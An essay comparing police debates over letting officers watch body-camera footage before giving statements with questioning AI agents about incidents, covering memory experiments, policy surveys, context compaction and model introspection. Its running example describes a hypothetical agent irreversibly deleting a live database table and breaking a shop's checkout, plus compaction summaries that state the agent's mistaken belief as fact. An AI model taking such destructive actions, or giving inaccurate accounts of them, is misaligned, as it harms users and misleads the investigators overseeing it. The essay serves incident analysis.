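# Should AI systems see their own records before explaining their actions?

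## The question for police officers and for AI systems

When something goes badly wrong at work, investigators usually have a record, which is whatever cameras, instruments or computers stored at the time, and an account, which is what someone involved says happened and why they did what they did. If both are available, somebody has to decide whether the person sees the record before or after giving the account. American police forces have argued about this since officers began wearing body cameras. The same decision now comes up with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer or online with little supervision. People can ask an agent to explain its actions in ordinary language, much as they would ask an employee.

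Suppose a company that sells garden tools online has an AI agent looking after its servers. An engineer tells the agent that the database disk is 94 percent full and asks it to free some space. The agent lists the database's tables by size, finds a large one named customers_old, and deletes it. The shop's checkout page still uses that table to look up customers' addresses, so orders start to fail within minutes. An investigator wants to ask the agent what happened and why. She has the stored text of the agent's whole run and can choose whether to show it to the agent before she asks.

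The case is plausible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a real agent that had remote access to its user's computer, made changes nobody intended, and left the computer unusable.

### Three questions in one

"What happened and why" combines three questions. The first is what occurred, including which table the agent deleted, with what command, at what time, and what broke. The second is what the agent perceived or believed when it acted, such as whether it read anything that showed the table was in use, or whether it took "old" to mean abandoned. The third is what caused the deletion, which may be something the agent has no information about, such as a tendency it acquired in training.

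The server's own logs can settle what occurred without any help from the agent. Belief is harder. Suppose the list of tables also had a column of open connections, and customers_old had forty of them. Ezell and colleagues separate four kinds of error that could lie behind the deletion:

- Observation: the agent failed to pick up the column at all.
- Understanding: it picked up the number but did not conclude that the table was in use.
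- Decision-making: it recognised the table as live and deleted it anyway, because freeing space was the task.
- Action execution: it settled on a different table and wrote the wrong name in the command.

The log entry for the deletion is the same in all four cases, but the remedy differs. A clearer listing might fix an error of observation, whereas an agent that recognises live data and deletes it anyway is a much more serious problem. Ezell and colleagues use these categories to label flaws in an agent's observable behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks as a human does. Describing what an agent "believed" does not require that assumption either.

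In the same framework, an agent's errors have earlier causes: system factors, such as training data or the developer's standing instructions, and contextual factors, such as a vague task or tools with more power than the task needs. The garden-tool company, for example, had given its agent permission to delete live tables. The agent could describe its beliefs with perfect accuracy without mentioning that permission.

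A police shooting raises separate questions in the same way. Say an officer shoots a man who turns out to have been holding a phone. Good footage can establish that the object was a phone, but not whether the officer took it for a gun. That matters a great deal because American law judges force from the standpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. A further question is what made the officer fire, which could have been fear, training or a colleague's shout.

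This is why it matters whether someone gives an account before or after seeing the record. Suppose the officer honestly believed the man had a gun, then watched the footage, and then told investigators that the man was holding a phone. The statement correctly describes what happened, but it is useless as evidence of what the officer believed. Psychologists use the term contamination when information learned after an event changes an account so that it no longer shows what the person perceived or believed at the time. Pre-review means seeing the record before giving a first account, and an independent account is one given without access to the record.

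### What the two kinds of record hold

A body camera is a small battery-powered video camera worn on the outside of an officer's uniform. While switched on, it continuously films a short silent loop. When the officer presses the button, the camera saves that loop and starts recording both picture and sound until the officer stops it. The loop lasts 60 seconds in New York, according to the NYPD's *Body Worn Cameras* (2026), and 120 seconds in Chicago, according to the Chicago Police Department's *Body Worn Cameras* (2026). The first minute or two of a recording therefore normally has no sound, and that may be when the trouble started. New York's cameras have a fixed field of view and no night vision, and officers can stop a recording but cannot pause or mute it. The camera films whatever is in front of the officer's chest, but it does not record what the officer was looking at or what the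 officer took it to be.

An agent's record is text that grows as the agent works. The agent is built around a language model, a program that continues whatever text it receives, one word or part of a word at a time. All the text the model has at a given moment is its context. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding, assembles the context, starting with the developer's standing instructions and then the engineer's message about the full disk. The model may first write out some reasoning, called the chain of thought, for instance that it should look for large tables nobody needs. It then writes a tool call, a line in a fixed format that makes the scaffolding do something outside the model, such as run a database command. The scaffolding runs the command and adds the output to the context, and the model continues from there. The agent listed the tables with one tool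 call and deleted customers_old with another.

The transcript is the stored text of the instructions, the tool calls, the outputs and, where the company keeps it, the chain of thought. It seems much more complete than body camera footage, since it can include every word that entered or left the model. Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep more, including separate logs for each part of the scaffolding, timestamps, and the exact model version and settings, so that investigators can reconstruct an incident. They also point out that the logs may not last. When they wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some approved customers agreements under which the company stored nothing unless the law required it.

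The officer was at the scene but does not see the footage until somebody plays it, whereas the agent often has its record available when it is questioned. If the investigator types her question into the same session, the text of the run is still in the context, whether or not anyone chose to show it to the agent. But a context has a maximum length, so in a long run the scaffolding may replace the earlier parts with a shorter summary, a step known as compaction. The agent then answers from the summary, and if the summary left out the forty open connections, the agent no longer has them in its context.

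The investigator can also question a fresh instance, which is a new run of the same model with none of the earlier context. If she supplies nothing, its context contains no sign that anyone deleted a table, so it can only guess at the reason for the deletion. Unlike asking an officer without the footage, asking an agent without the transcript can therefore mean several quite different arrangements, and somebody has to pick one.

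### Three police policies

The US Department of Justice's *Officer Review of Body-Worn Camera Recordings After an Incident* sets out three policies that a department can choose from for incidents in which an officer uses force.

| Policy | What the officer does |
|---|---|
| Never review | Gives an account and never sees the recording |
| Account first, then review | Gives an interview or writes a report, then watches the recording and may add to the account, noting what changed |
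| Review first | Watches the recording before any interview or report |

A ban on ever watching the footage is the rarest of these policies. Under the account-first policy, investigators usually start with a perceptual interview, in which they ask what the officer saw, heard and believed before the officer watches the footage.

Real policies are more complicated than the table, mostly because departments treat "critical incidents," which generally include police shootings and deaths in custody, differently from routine ones. Washington, DC, bars officers from seeing any footage of a shooting before giving a statement but allows it for less serious force, according to the Police Executive Research Forum's *Body-Worn Cameras A Decade Later* (2023). The Los Angeles police chief told the Forum that officers there should generally watch first, unless the department has information pointing to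 wrongdoing. Denver lets officers watch before giving a statement about a critical incident, but a commander reported that they nearly always decline after talking to their lawyers.

State law often determines whether officers may watch body-camera footage before giving their account. Florida requires police agencies to let officers watch it before they write a report or give a statement. The Texas attorney general has interpreted state law as entitling an officer who shoots someone to see the footage from every officer who wore a camera at the scene. Illinois allowed pre-review in 2015 but in 2021 forbade it for officers involved in or witnessing shootings, other deadly force, or force that causes great bodily harm. California leaves the matter to each department. The Department of Justice looked at nine states and found that most specifically allowed officers to watch first, while at least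 two prohibited it.

### Two police bodies, two answers

The Police Executive Research Forum is a Washington research organisation whose members include police chiefs, other officials and academics. In 2014, when few departments had cameras, it published the first comprehensive guidelines for using them, with funding from the Justice Department. It advised letting officers watch the footage before making a statement, for four reasons. Most of the police executives it had consulted were in favour. Watching would help officers remember and report more accurately. The recording was the best evidence available, since stress does not affect it. And a jury might see differences between the report and the video, which could damage a case or unfairly discredit the officer.

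By 2023 many of those executives had changed their minds. The Police Executive Research Forum interviewed more than 40 police leaders, prosecutors and camera administrators, and held two large meetings where much of the discussion was about this subject. It then reversed its advice for critical incidents and recommended a "hybrid" model, in which investigators hold a perceptual interview first, then let the officer watch the footage and offer clarifications (Police Executive Research Forum, 2024). Its reason was mainly legal: investigators need to establish what the officer perceived and whether acting on it was reasonable, and a first statement from memory is the evidence for that.

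Participants at those meetings disagreed about whether watching the video does any harm. The Police Executive Research Forum's *Should officers be allowed to view body-worn camera footage* (2023) quotes John Mueller, chief of the New York Metropolitan Transportation Authority's police, who saw nothing wrong with it because "it's not going to change anything". He is right that watching does not change the video. Lorie Fridell, a criminologist and former research director of the Forum, answered that both memory and video are fallible, but that the video can taint the officer's memory and not the other way around. Her argument is strong because it does not depend on memory being reliable. It implies only that investigators should collect the officer's account before showing the video, because memory is the more fragile evidence.

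In May 2024 the Major Cities Chiefs Association, which represents the chiefs of large cities, took the opposite position. Its *MCCA Policy Recommendation* (Smith, 2024) argued that officers should watch the footage before making any statement or report about a critical incident. Memory under extreme stress is poor. In a 2009 study of more than 100 officers involved in shootings, 94 percent reported distorted perceptions before or while they fired. Courts have long allowed witnesses to refresh their memories from notes before testifying, and footage serves the same purpose. Smith also objected to the perceptual interview. Investigators will take notes or record it, lawyers may be able to obtain the results, and once a statement is on file, he wrote, "it cannot be unsaid". If the officer then watches the video and corrects the first statement, the file will contain two conflicting statements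 from one witness, which anyone could use to call the officer a liar.

Smith acknowledged research suggesting that watching footage might add things to an officer's memory that the officer never perceived, or cause other memories to fade. Experiments with police officers have tested some of these effects.

Much of the disagreement is about what the account is for. Smith wants it to be accurate, by which he mostly means that it should agree with what occurred. By that standard, there seems to be little reason to hold back the best evidence. But an account that agrees with the footage because the officer has just watched it adds little. The Forum's newer position treats the account as evidence of what the officer believed, which the footage can't show. Smith's 94 percent figure can support either side. If nearly every officer in a shooting has a distorted perception of it, investigators should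 be slow to trust those officers about what occurred. They should also want the distortion written down before it disappears, since it may explain why the officer fired.

No theory of memory will remove the worry that honest officers may look like liars, because that worry is about how lawyers and juries treat discrepancies.

The investigator at the garden-tool company can already learn most of what happened from the transcript. If she questions the agent at all, she presumably wants to know what it believed or what caused its actions, which puts her closer to the Forum's position than to the chiefs'. It is much less certain that an agent can provide that kind of evidence than that an officer can.

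### How many departments let officers watch first

Three figures come up repeatedly. All concern review before a statement about a critical incident.

| Source of the figure | Sample | Share allowing pre-review |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Justice Assistance review, 2019 | 304 policies from agencies in a federal camera-funding programme | About 92% (average over four years) |
| Police Executive Research Forum survey, 2023 | 156 member agencies | 56% |
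| Major Cities Chiefs Association survey, reported in 2024 | Members that replied, number not given | 60% |

The figures in the first two rows come from different samples. The 92 percent describes agencies that had received federal money for cameras, and the 56 percent describes members of a police organisation who answered a survey, so the two figures alone don't establish a fall, though people often read them that way. The Forum concedes that the results are not strictly comparable, but argues that a gap of 36 points is too big for differences in method alone to explain. That seems likely, but it is a judgement rather than a calculation. A smaller problem is that the 56 percent counts only agencies that allow officers to watch first in all incidents, so some of the remaining 44 percent may allow it in some. Another is that the Forum attributes the 56 percent in one place to its survey of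 156 agencies and in another to its review of 127 written policies.

The federal funding programme provides better evidence of a trend because it analysed its grantees' policies in the same way each year. The Department of Justice reports that 95 percent of agencies funded in 2015 allowed pre-review after a critical incident, compared with 88 percent of those funded in 2018, 64 percent in 2019 and 71 percent in 2020. These agencies are not a random sample of American police either, and the share rose in the final year, but the overall decline cannot be due to a switch between surveys. Over the same years, between 89 and 99 percent of agencies let officers watch their recordings for routine reports, so the decline was limited to critical incidents.

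The chiefs' 60 percent does not show that the trend has reversed, because it comes from a different group, big-city departments. Without the number of replies, nobody can say how well it represents even those departments. In both the 2023 and 2024 surveys, a majority of the agencies that answered still let officers watch first.

### Policy in 2025 and 2026

The Justice Department's report, which appeared after the chiefs' statement of May 2024, found no support in the research for barring officers from ever seeing their footage. It accepted both account-first and review-first as best practices, and told agencies to weigh the arguments and consult the people affected. The law professor Farber argued that year in *Write Before You Watch* that officers should write their accounts before watching the footage in every incident, not only the serious ones. She reasoned that footage can alter memory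 just as easily in an ordinary arrest.

President Biden had ordered the Justice Department's study in Executive Order 14074 of May 2022. President Trump's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked that order and 77 other orders and memoranda on 20 January 2025. The department's website now labels the report as archived content that may be outdated. The revocation probably had little practical effect on pre-review, because the report had only advised local police. The rules that bind officers come from state laws, union agreements and departments' own policies, which the revocation did not change.

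Those rules still vary. The Chicago Police Department reissued its camera directive on 30 June 2026 to comply with the Illinois act, which since 2021 has barred pre-review after shootings and other serious uses of force. *Police recruits' perceptions of the utility of viewing body-worn camera footage* (Deck, Porter and colleagues, 2025) describes a continuing debate among policymakers and academics. In May 2026, twelve years after the Forum's first guidelines, the police training firm Calibre Press published *The Case for Delaying Video Review in Officer-Involved Critical Incident Investigations*, which still only suggests that investigators consider taking an officer's first statement before showing the video.

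## How watching the footage changes an officer's report

A report can be accurate about the event, such as the fact that the man was holding a phone, without being accurate about what the officer saw, heard and believed at the time. In a 2016 analysis quoted by the Department of Justice, Grady, Butler and Loftus warned that watching the footage first can make a report more accurate about the event but less accurate about what the officer perceived.

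Suppose an officer chases a man down a corridor and shoots him, and four details later matter to the investigation.

| Detail | What the officer remembers | What the footage shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shots the officer fired | Three | Six |
| A loud bang just before | A gunshot | A slamming door |
| Other people in the corridor | Nobody | A woman behind the man |
| The man's jacket | Black | Black |

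If the officer writes from memory, all four details match what he perceived, but only the jacket matches what happened. If he watches the footage and writes down what it shows, he describes the event correctly, but the other three details no longer match what he perceived.

The example assumes memory is more reliable than it is. Memory, like footage, is an imperfect record of what an officer perceived. In *Body-Worn Cameras Improve Law Enforcement Officer Report Writing Accuracy*, Dawes, Heegaard and colleagues cite a test of federal law enforcement trainees who had just been through a stressful scenario. Only 57 percent could remember when in the scenario lethal force had been justified. People also tend to fill gaps in memory with what usually happens in similar situations, and officers go to many similar calls. So even an independent account can misstate what the officer perceived.

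In *Principles for Developing a Body-Worn Camera Policy for Police Officers* (2023), Kathy Pezdek, a cognitive scientist at Claremont Graduate University, compares the problem to telling a fingerprint examiner that the suspect's DNA was at the scene and then asking whether the print is the suspect's too. If the examiner says yes, investigators no longer have two independent pieces of evidence. Pezdek adds that a report that matches the footage should arouse suspicion. That seems right for fine detail, since the officer was under stress and had a different view from the camera's. On the main facts, though, an honest officer's report should usually match the footage from a working camera.

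Researchers staged the events in these experiments, so they can check a participant's report against what happened, but they have no recording of what the participant perceived. Nearly all the accuracy figures therefore show how closely reports match the event, and evidence about perception has to come from less direct measures.

### What footage could do to memory

Footage may help an officer remember an event for the same reason that going back to a place helps people remember what happened there. A memory is easier to retrieve when something from the original scene is present again, which psychologists call cued recall. Footage might also bring back things the camera missed, such as what the officer was thinking or who was standing to one side. *Law and (rec)order* (Adams, Paterson and MacDougall, 2020) cites research on SenseCam, a camera worn round the neck that takes a stream of photographs.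 People who looked through their photographs remembered more about the day, including events that weren't in any of the pictures.

The footage also gives the officer new information. In experiments on the misinformation effect, people learn a detail after an event and later remember it as part of the event. Body-camera footage is mostly accurate, but a true detail that the officer never noticed can distort their account of what they perceived, just as a false one can. In an article for the website Police1, Vredeveldt and Kesteloo, a legal psychologist and a lawyer in Amsterdam, write that officers can become convinced they observed something during an incident when they saw it only in the footage.

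A third possibility is retrieval-induced forgetting, in which remembering one part of an event makes other parts harder to recall. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo give the example of a robbery with two getaway cars, only one of which is on the recording. After watching, the officer may describe that car in detail and forget to mention the other. Studies of photographs provide some evidence for this effect, but it is not strong. Koutstaal and colleagues found in 1998 that looking at photographs of some parts of an event slightly weakened memory for the rest, but only in some of their experiments. In 2020 Henkel and Milliken had people crop a photograph and look at the cropped version several days later. In a final test, they remembered what was left in the picture better and what they had cut out worse.

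Officers who watch the footage should report more details from outside the camera's view if cued recall has the stronger effect, and fewer if retrieval-induced forgetting does.

Cognitive offloading would harm memory earlier, during the incident. People sometimes put less effort into remembering things they expect to be able to look up. In a 2011 experiment by Sparrow and colleagues, people who typed out statements were more likely to remember the ones they believed the computer had erased. If officers do the same, promising them pre-review might weaken their memories before anyone has played a recording, which would affect officers most if their cameras then failed.

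In *Misplacing Memory*, Blaskovits, Jenkins and colleagues (2021) tested this idea at Carleton University with 50 serving Canadian officers. Each officer answered a staged call about a man who had broken his probation conditions. The man threatened to kill himself with a knife and eventually took out a gun and fired. Officers wore belts that gave them an electric shock if a shot hit them, and their heart rates peaked at 149 beats a minute on average, against about 70 at rest. The researchers gave 26 officers a camera and promised they could watch the footage before writing their reports, but afterwards pretended that the recording had failed. The other 24 wore no camera and knew they would have to rely on memory.

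Officers who expected footage did not remember less than the others, contrary to prediction. In the 46 reports analysed, officers with cameras gave about 93 details on average and those without gave about 89, a difference that was not statistically significant. In both groups, about 88 percent of the details were correct, and officers each reported four or five things that were never there.

This is good evidence against a large effect but not against a moderate one. Officers varied so much in how many details they gave that a rough 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from about 15 fewer details with a camera to about 23 more. Their force did not issue body cameras, so they may not have trusted the device enough to rely on it, while officers who use one every day might. But earlier offloading experiments used things like museum objects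 and trivia, and people may not offload information that their safety or career depends on. Some of the earlier results may not have been caused by offloading. Soares and Storm found in 2018 that people remembered paintings less well after photographing them, even when they knew the app would delete the pictures. That suggests that handling the camera distracts people, and a body camera needs no handling once it is on.

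Finally, an officer can change a report on purpose. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo mention that officers might give fewer details to avoid being caught in a mistake, or play down force that the camera missed. Blaskovits and Bennell pointed out in a 2020 review that an officer might also notice a gun in the footage and claim it was the reason for firing. Anderson et al. (2025) found that the public trusts officers less when report and footage disagree, which gives even an honest officer a reason to match the video. Someone who reads the finished report usually cannot tell whether the footage changed the officer's memory or the officer changed the report deliberately.

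### Correcting a report against the video

The experiment by Dawes and colleagues, published in 2015, used 11 officers from the Phoenix area. Each climbed four flights of stairs to a room where a man and a woman were arguing while a third person sat drinking beer. The man provoked a struggle, and a training dummy took his place once the officer used force. Meanwhile the woman hid some drugs and a handgun that had been lying in plain view. The officer then dealt with two more staged calls, meant only as distractions, and wrote a report on the first call 15 to 20 minutes after it ended. After that, the officer watched the recording from a glasses-mounted camera, with no time limit and the option of going frame by frame, and amended the report.

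The officers corrected an average of 2.63 minor errors, 5.4 moderate ones and 0.9 major ones. Many of the corrections concerned what people had said, while others fixed the number or order of uses of force. The Department of Justice summarises this by giving the three averages as the errors in the first reports and adding that the officers corrected all of them. That is misleading, because the averages count only the errors that officers corrected. Dawes and colleagues list the remaining errors separately, and some are serious:

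- Eight of the 11 officers never mentioned the third person in the room, who was visible on all eight of their recordings.
- Two officers left out a total of nine uses of force that their own cameras had clearly filmed.
- Six left out important actions by the man or woman that were on their recordings.
- Nobody reported the handgun, although only one officer's recording showed it clearly.

Nine of the 11 nevertheless said they were very confident in the detail of their amended reports. At least six of those nine must have left out the third person. The researchers never asked about the omission, so the officers may have seen this person in the footage and decided the detail wasn't worth adding. But officers can use a recording to correct a report only if they notice the discrepancy, and those who had concentrated on the man during the struggle may have concentrated on him again while watching.

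The experiment also had no comparison group that reread its reports without seeing any footage. The researchers graded the reports themselves, knowing which version was which. TASER, which made the cameras, paid for the work, and four of the six authors had ties to the company.

A larger Dutch experiment from 2021 had a comparison group. According to the Department of Justice, 102 officers took part in pairs, responding to an emergency call about physical abuse with one officer in each pair wearing a camera. The two then went to separate rooms, where one watched the footage before writing a report and the other wrote first. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they reported or how accurately. Officers who wrote first could then watch the footage and revise, and their revised reports were significantly more accurate and complete than their originals. Vredeveldt and Kesteloo,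 who worked on the experiment, conclude that footage is useful as long as officers first write down what they remember.

Two other experiments had conflicting results on whether watching footage reduces errors. In 2020 Blaskovits and colleagues compared 51 officers, some of whom watched their footage before writing. Those who watched gave more details, but they were no more accurate and made no fewer errors. In 2022 Boivin and Gendron tested 362 police recruits in a simulated use-of-force exercise. Half wore cameras, and half of those watched their recordings. According to the Department of Justice, recruits who watched made fewer factual errors. Recruits with cameras also wrote more accurate reports than those without. This is the opposite of what offloading would lead one to expect, unless the whole advantage came from the recruits who watched.

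### A theft in virtual reality

Adams and colleagues give the most detailed account of what people add to and remove from their reports after watching footage. Their participants were 97 students, mostly undergraduates of about 20, who put on virtual-reality headsets and imagined they were police officers in a bar. For about two minutes they could look in any direction while people socialised around them. Two men came in, stole a woman's purse and other belongings, and ran off. There were also subtler signs of drug use elsewhere in the room. A sensor on each student's chest served as a virtual body camera, recording a 60-degree view.

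The students came back about a week later. Half wrote a statement about the theft from memory, while the other half wrote about an unrelated mountain scene from the practice session. Then half of each group watched their own chest-camera footage once, without pausing, and the rest watched part of a nature documentary. Students who had already written a statement could then amend it, and the others wrote theirs for the first time. This design let the researchers separate the effect of watching the footage from the effect of writing first. They compared every statement with a list of 443 details that someone could have reported.

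| Group | Correct details | Wrong details | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote first, then watched footage and amended | 42.29 | 0.79 | 98.0% |
| Watched footage, then wrote | 47.08 | 1.04 | 97.4% |
| Wrote first, then watched documentary and could amend | 29.00 | 3.48 | 89.3% |
| Watched documentary, then wrote | 29.13 | 2.88 | 90.9% |

Watching the footage raised accuracy, the share of reported details that were correct, from roughly 90 percent to 98 percent and added more than a dozen correct details to the average statement. Writing first made no significant difference to the final statement, whether or not the student had watched the footage. If a department cares only about how well the final report matches the event, this experiment gives it strong reasons to show officers the footage at some point but little reason to prefer either order.

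The edits are more informative than the final scores. All the students who wrote first and then watched their footage changed their statements, making nearly 16 changes each on average. On average, each student added 10.54 correct details, corrected 1.54 wrong ones, and removed 0.71 wrong ones, but also removed 2.29 correct details and added 0.50 wrong ones. Among the students who had seen the documentary, 40 percent changed nothing, and the group averaged little more than one change each. A second chance to edit therefore led to few changes by itself, which makes it more likely that the corrections in Phoenix and the Netherlands came from the footage.

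The students who watched their footage deleted about three correct details for every wrong one, but they added so many others that their accuracy still went up. The standard deviation of the deletions was 5.12, more than twice the average, so a few students must have removed a lot of correct material while many removed little or none.

### Deleting what the camera missed

The correct details that students deleted were ones their cameras had not filmed. On average, a student's head pointed 38 degrees away from the chest, so students could see much that the camera did not record. Students whose heads turned further from their chests also reported more off-camera details. Adams and colleagues call the deletions camera conformity, meaning that people match their account to the recording by leaving out things they experienced but the camera missed.

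Off-camera details made up 8 percent of the correct details in final statements by students who had not watched their footage, and 4 percent for those who had. These percentages overstate the loss, because the students who watched also reported far more correct details overall. Eight percent of 29 is a little over two details, and 4 percent of 45 is a little under two, so much of the drop in the percentage comes from the extra on-camera details. The deletions are better evidence of loss, because each of those students had written down a correct detail and then removed it.

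Adams and colleagues expected writing first to protect off-camera details, because recalling something strengthens the memory of it. A 2013 study by Hope and colleagues gave some support for this, finding that officers who wrote an initial statement before talking to colleagues were less likely to copy the colleagues' mistakes. But in the virtual bar, writing first did not keep off-camera details in the final statement. Writing first may help people resist adding false details without stopping them from removing true ones.

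Forgetting alone can't explain the deletions, because the students had their original statements in front of them while amending them. A student who deleted an off-camera detail must have decided to do so. Perhaps she no longer believed it because she couldn't find it on the video, or perhaps she still believed it but wanted her statement to match the video. The experiment doesn't show which. Either way, strengthening the original memory would not necessarily help, because the student is choosing between her own memory and a source she trusts more.

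Interviews with police recruits help explain that choice. Deck and colleagues put 112 recruits through a realistic lethal-force scenario, showed them their footage and asked what they thought of it. The recruits considered the footage a true record of what had happened and better than their own memory. Some noticed discrepancies, but they mostly said the footage added to or refined what they remembered. The researchers studied opinions and did not measure accuracy. Still, someone who sees the video as the truth has an obvious reason to delete from a report whatever the video doesn't show.

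Writing a statement before watching the footage preserves off-camera details only if somebody saves that first version separately, because camera conformity changes the final one. Suppose a student turned her head and saw someone using drugs in a corner while her chest camera pointed at the thieves. She mentions it in her first statement but removes it after watching the footage. An investigator who keeps only the amended statement loses that observation, but one who keeps both versions can see what she removed and ask her why.

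### Memory for state of mind

An officer's fear, or belief that a man was reaching for a weapon, is closer to what courts want to know than off-camera details of the event are. Few experiments have measured these states of mind. The Department of Justice found only one experiment, by Pezdek, Shapland and Barragan in 2022, that directly tested how body-camera footage affects officers' memories.

In that experiment, 61 officers went through two scenarios in a shooting simulator. They answered questions straight afterwards and again a short time later. Before the second round, some of them watched the footage of one scenario. Watching it generally made their memory of the event more accurate. It also led them to change their answers more between rounds, dropping more of what they had first recalled and adding more new details. The researchers concluded that watching the footage altered officers'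 memory of their own state of mind as well as of the event. In a further experiment, watching the footage several times did not improve memory.

*Cognitive Consequences of Viewing Body-Worn Camera Video Footage* (Hengerer, 2018), an earlier conference poster from the same university, reported a similar effect on memory for state of mind. Participants played part of a first-person shooting game that simulated a police use of force. Watching a video of their own play changed how they remembered their state of mind but not how they remembered the event. The finding about memory of the event differs from the result with the 61 officers.

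An officer's answer can change after he watches the footage without becoming less accurate. If he first says he felt calm, then watches the video and says he was frightened, the footage may have helped him remember the fear. Or he may have seen how dangerous the situation looked and concluded that he must have been afraid. Researchers have no record of what he felt to check either answer against, and an investigator cannot tell whether the new answer came from memory or from the video. The Department of Justice calls the 2022 results definitive, which is too strong for one experiment with 61 officers, and it goes on to ask for more research.

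### Why the results differ

Most of the experiments found that footage improves accuracy about the event, but Blaskovits and colleagues found no improvement with 51 officers, and the Dutch team found none when it compared its two groups. This is probably partly because some people write long, careful reports and others write short, vague ones, and in a small experiment those differences can hide the effect of the footage. Comparing two drafts by the same person avoids this problem, and when the Dutch team did so, it found that the footage made a significant difference. Boivin and Gendron did find a difference between groups, with seven times as many participants as Blaskovits and colleagues.

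The researchers also counted errors differently. Dawes and colleagues treated leaving out a punch or a gun as an error, whereas Adams and colleagues counted omissions against completeness but not accuracy. In the second study, a student who correctly reported five things but left out the theft would have scored 100 percent for accuracy. When one team says that footage reduced errors and another says that it added detail without reducing errors, they may partly be describing the same improvement.

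The delay before writing also affects how much the footage changes a report. The students in the virtual bar waited a week before writing, so they had forgotten more and the footage could restore more. The Phoenix officers wrote within about 20 minutes, and the Dutch officers wrote shortly after their exercise. In practice, officers often write at the end of a shift, hours later, so their delay falls between these.

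Students differ from officers in what they know and what they have at stake, as well as in memory. Officers know what a use-of-force report needs and that a lawyer may one day compare it with the video. The students had only course credit at stake and still deleted true observations to fit the recording. An officer under investigation has much more to lose from a discrepancy, so camera conformity may well be stronger in real cases, but none of these experiments could test that. Simulators create some stress, as the heart rates in the Carleton experiment show, but nobody in them fears dying or going to prison.

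The virtual bar probably also understated how much a camera misses. Most of the action took place in one room, and the camera recorded from beginning to end without the student having to switch it on, whereas real cameras often start late or point the wrong way. The simulated camera did have a narrower view than some current models (60 degrees, compared with up to 130), which would have made it miss more. Adams and colleagues still expect more details to be off camera when the wearer moves around or the recording is incomplete.

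## What an AI system can recall apart from its records

The reason to take an officer's account of an incident before showing them the footage is to record their memory before the footage can change it. The same policy makes sense for an AI agent only if the agent has information about the incident apart from the stored text. Most of today's agents have little or none, though they may be able to get information from the text that a human reader cannot.

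### Five ways to question the agent

Suppose that just before the agent deleted customers_old, it wrote in its chain of thought that the table looked like a leftover from a migration. It wrote nothing about the forty open connections in the list. The investigator could question the agent in at least five ways.

| Setting | What the agent has about the incident | What it would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
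| The original run, paused | Instructions, list of tables, command, chain of thought | Any influence on its choice that it did not write down |
| The same run without its chain of thought | Instructions, list of tables, command | Also what it took the table to be |
| The run after compaction | A summary, perhaps with the last few messages | Also whatever the summary left out |
| A fresh instance given the transcript | The same text as the original run, if the transcript is complete | The same as the original run |
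| A fresh instance given nothing | General tendencies from training | Everything specific to the incident |

Software can discard a model's chain of thought automatically. *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* (Kocakir and Ugurdag, 2026) cites OpenAI guidance describing conversations in which the software discards the model's reasoning after each turn and keeps only the inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes similar removal, although newer Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default. On a system that discards reasoning, the investigator's question starts a new turn and so may remove the remark about the migration. Anyone who read the table's name, including the agent, could still infer that the agent had probably taken the table for a leftover.

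Compaction can do more damage, because the software drops every message before the summary, as Anthropic's *Compaction* explains. Developers can keep the last few turns word for word, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* suggests writing custom instructions if the standard summary leaves out something a later turn needs. If the summary of the garden-tool run reads "deleted an unused table to free space", it states the agent's mistaken belief as fact, and an agent that answers from the summary will repeat it. Software can also clear old tool outputs from a running context, as Anthropic's *Context editing* describes. That could leave the deletion command but remove the list of tables, and the agent could then no longer tell whether it had ever received the connection counts.

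A fresh instance given no records still has the same weights as the original run. These are the numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed while the model runs. A general habit of deleting things labelled "old" would be in those weights. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) tested whether a model can describe such tendencies. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model to choose products for 100 characters, such as washing machines for Gregor Samsa. The model had to learn each character's hidden preferences about features like noise and price from examples of choices. Then, in a separate context, they asked it to state those preferences as numbers.

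Partway through training, the model's choices matched the hidden preferences well (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match), but its descriptions of those choices were poor (a correlation of 0.25 with the choices themselves). With more training, the two correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe anything. After training, the descriptions from two smaller models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, tended to contradict their choices. A fresh instance's descriptions may therefore be useful evidence of its habits, but they can't show whether a habit affected a particular run.

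### The recomputation argument

There is a general argument that questioning the original run has no advantage over questioning a fresh instance that has the transcript. It has four steps:

1. A model's weights and its context together fix its internal state.
2. A complete transcript restores the context.
3. The same model, given the complete transcript, therefore regains the internal state it had during the incident.
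4. The model holds nothing else about the incident, so there is no separate memory to protect.

The internal state in the first step consists of activations, long lists of numbers that the model computes for each word as the word passes through its layers. Servers keep some of these numbers in a key-value cache so that the model does not have to process the whole text again for every new word. Kocakir and Ugurdag point out that the text and the weights completely determine what is in the cache, so it holds no further information about the run, even though it can look like a memory of it. This is true even though the model usually picks each next word partly at random, because the outcome of each pick is a word in the text. Pakniyat (2026), which uses control theory to describe language models, proves mathematically that working from the cache is equivalent to processing the full text again.

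The proof depends on the fact that when these models process a word, they can draw on earlier words but never on later ones. Adding text at the end therefore leaves all the earlier activations unchanged, whereas in people, information learned after an event can alter the memory itself. If the investigator shows the agent the checkout errors, the numbers it computed while reading the list of tables stay the same. Its answer may still be contaminated, because the answer comes after the errors and draws on everything before it. But she can cut the context back to just before the deletion and ask her question there, which nobody can do with an officer.

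The second step requires the same text in the same order, with the same markers showing who wrote what. An investigator who pastes the log into a new conversation under the question "Why did this agent delete the table?" puts new text before the log, which changes the activations for all of it. She also turns the agent's own words into a user's words. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, was more certain about each next word when its own writing appeared as its own turn than when the same writing appeared as the user's. A pasted log therefore gives a fresh instance the information from the run but doesn't restore the agent's internal state during the run.

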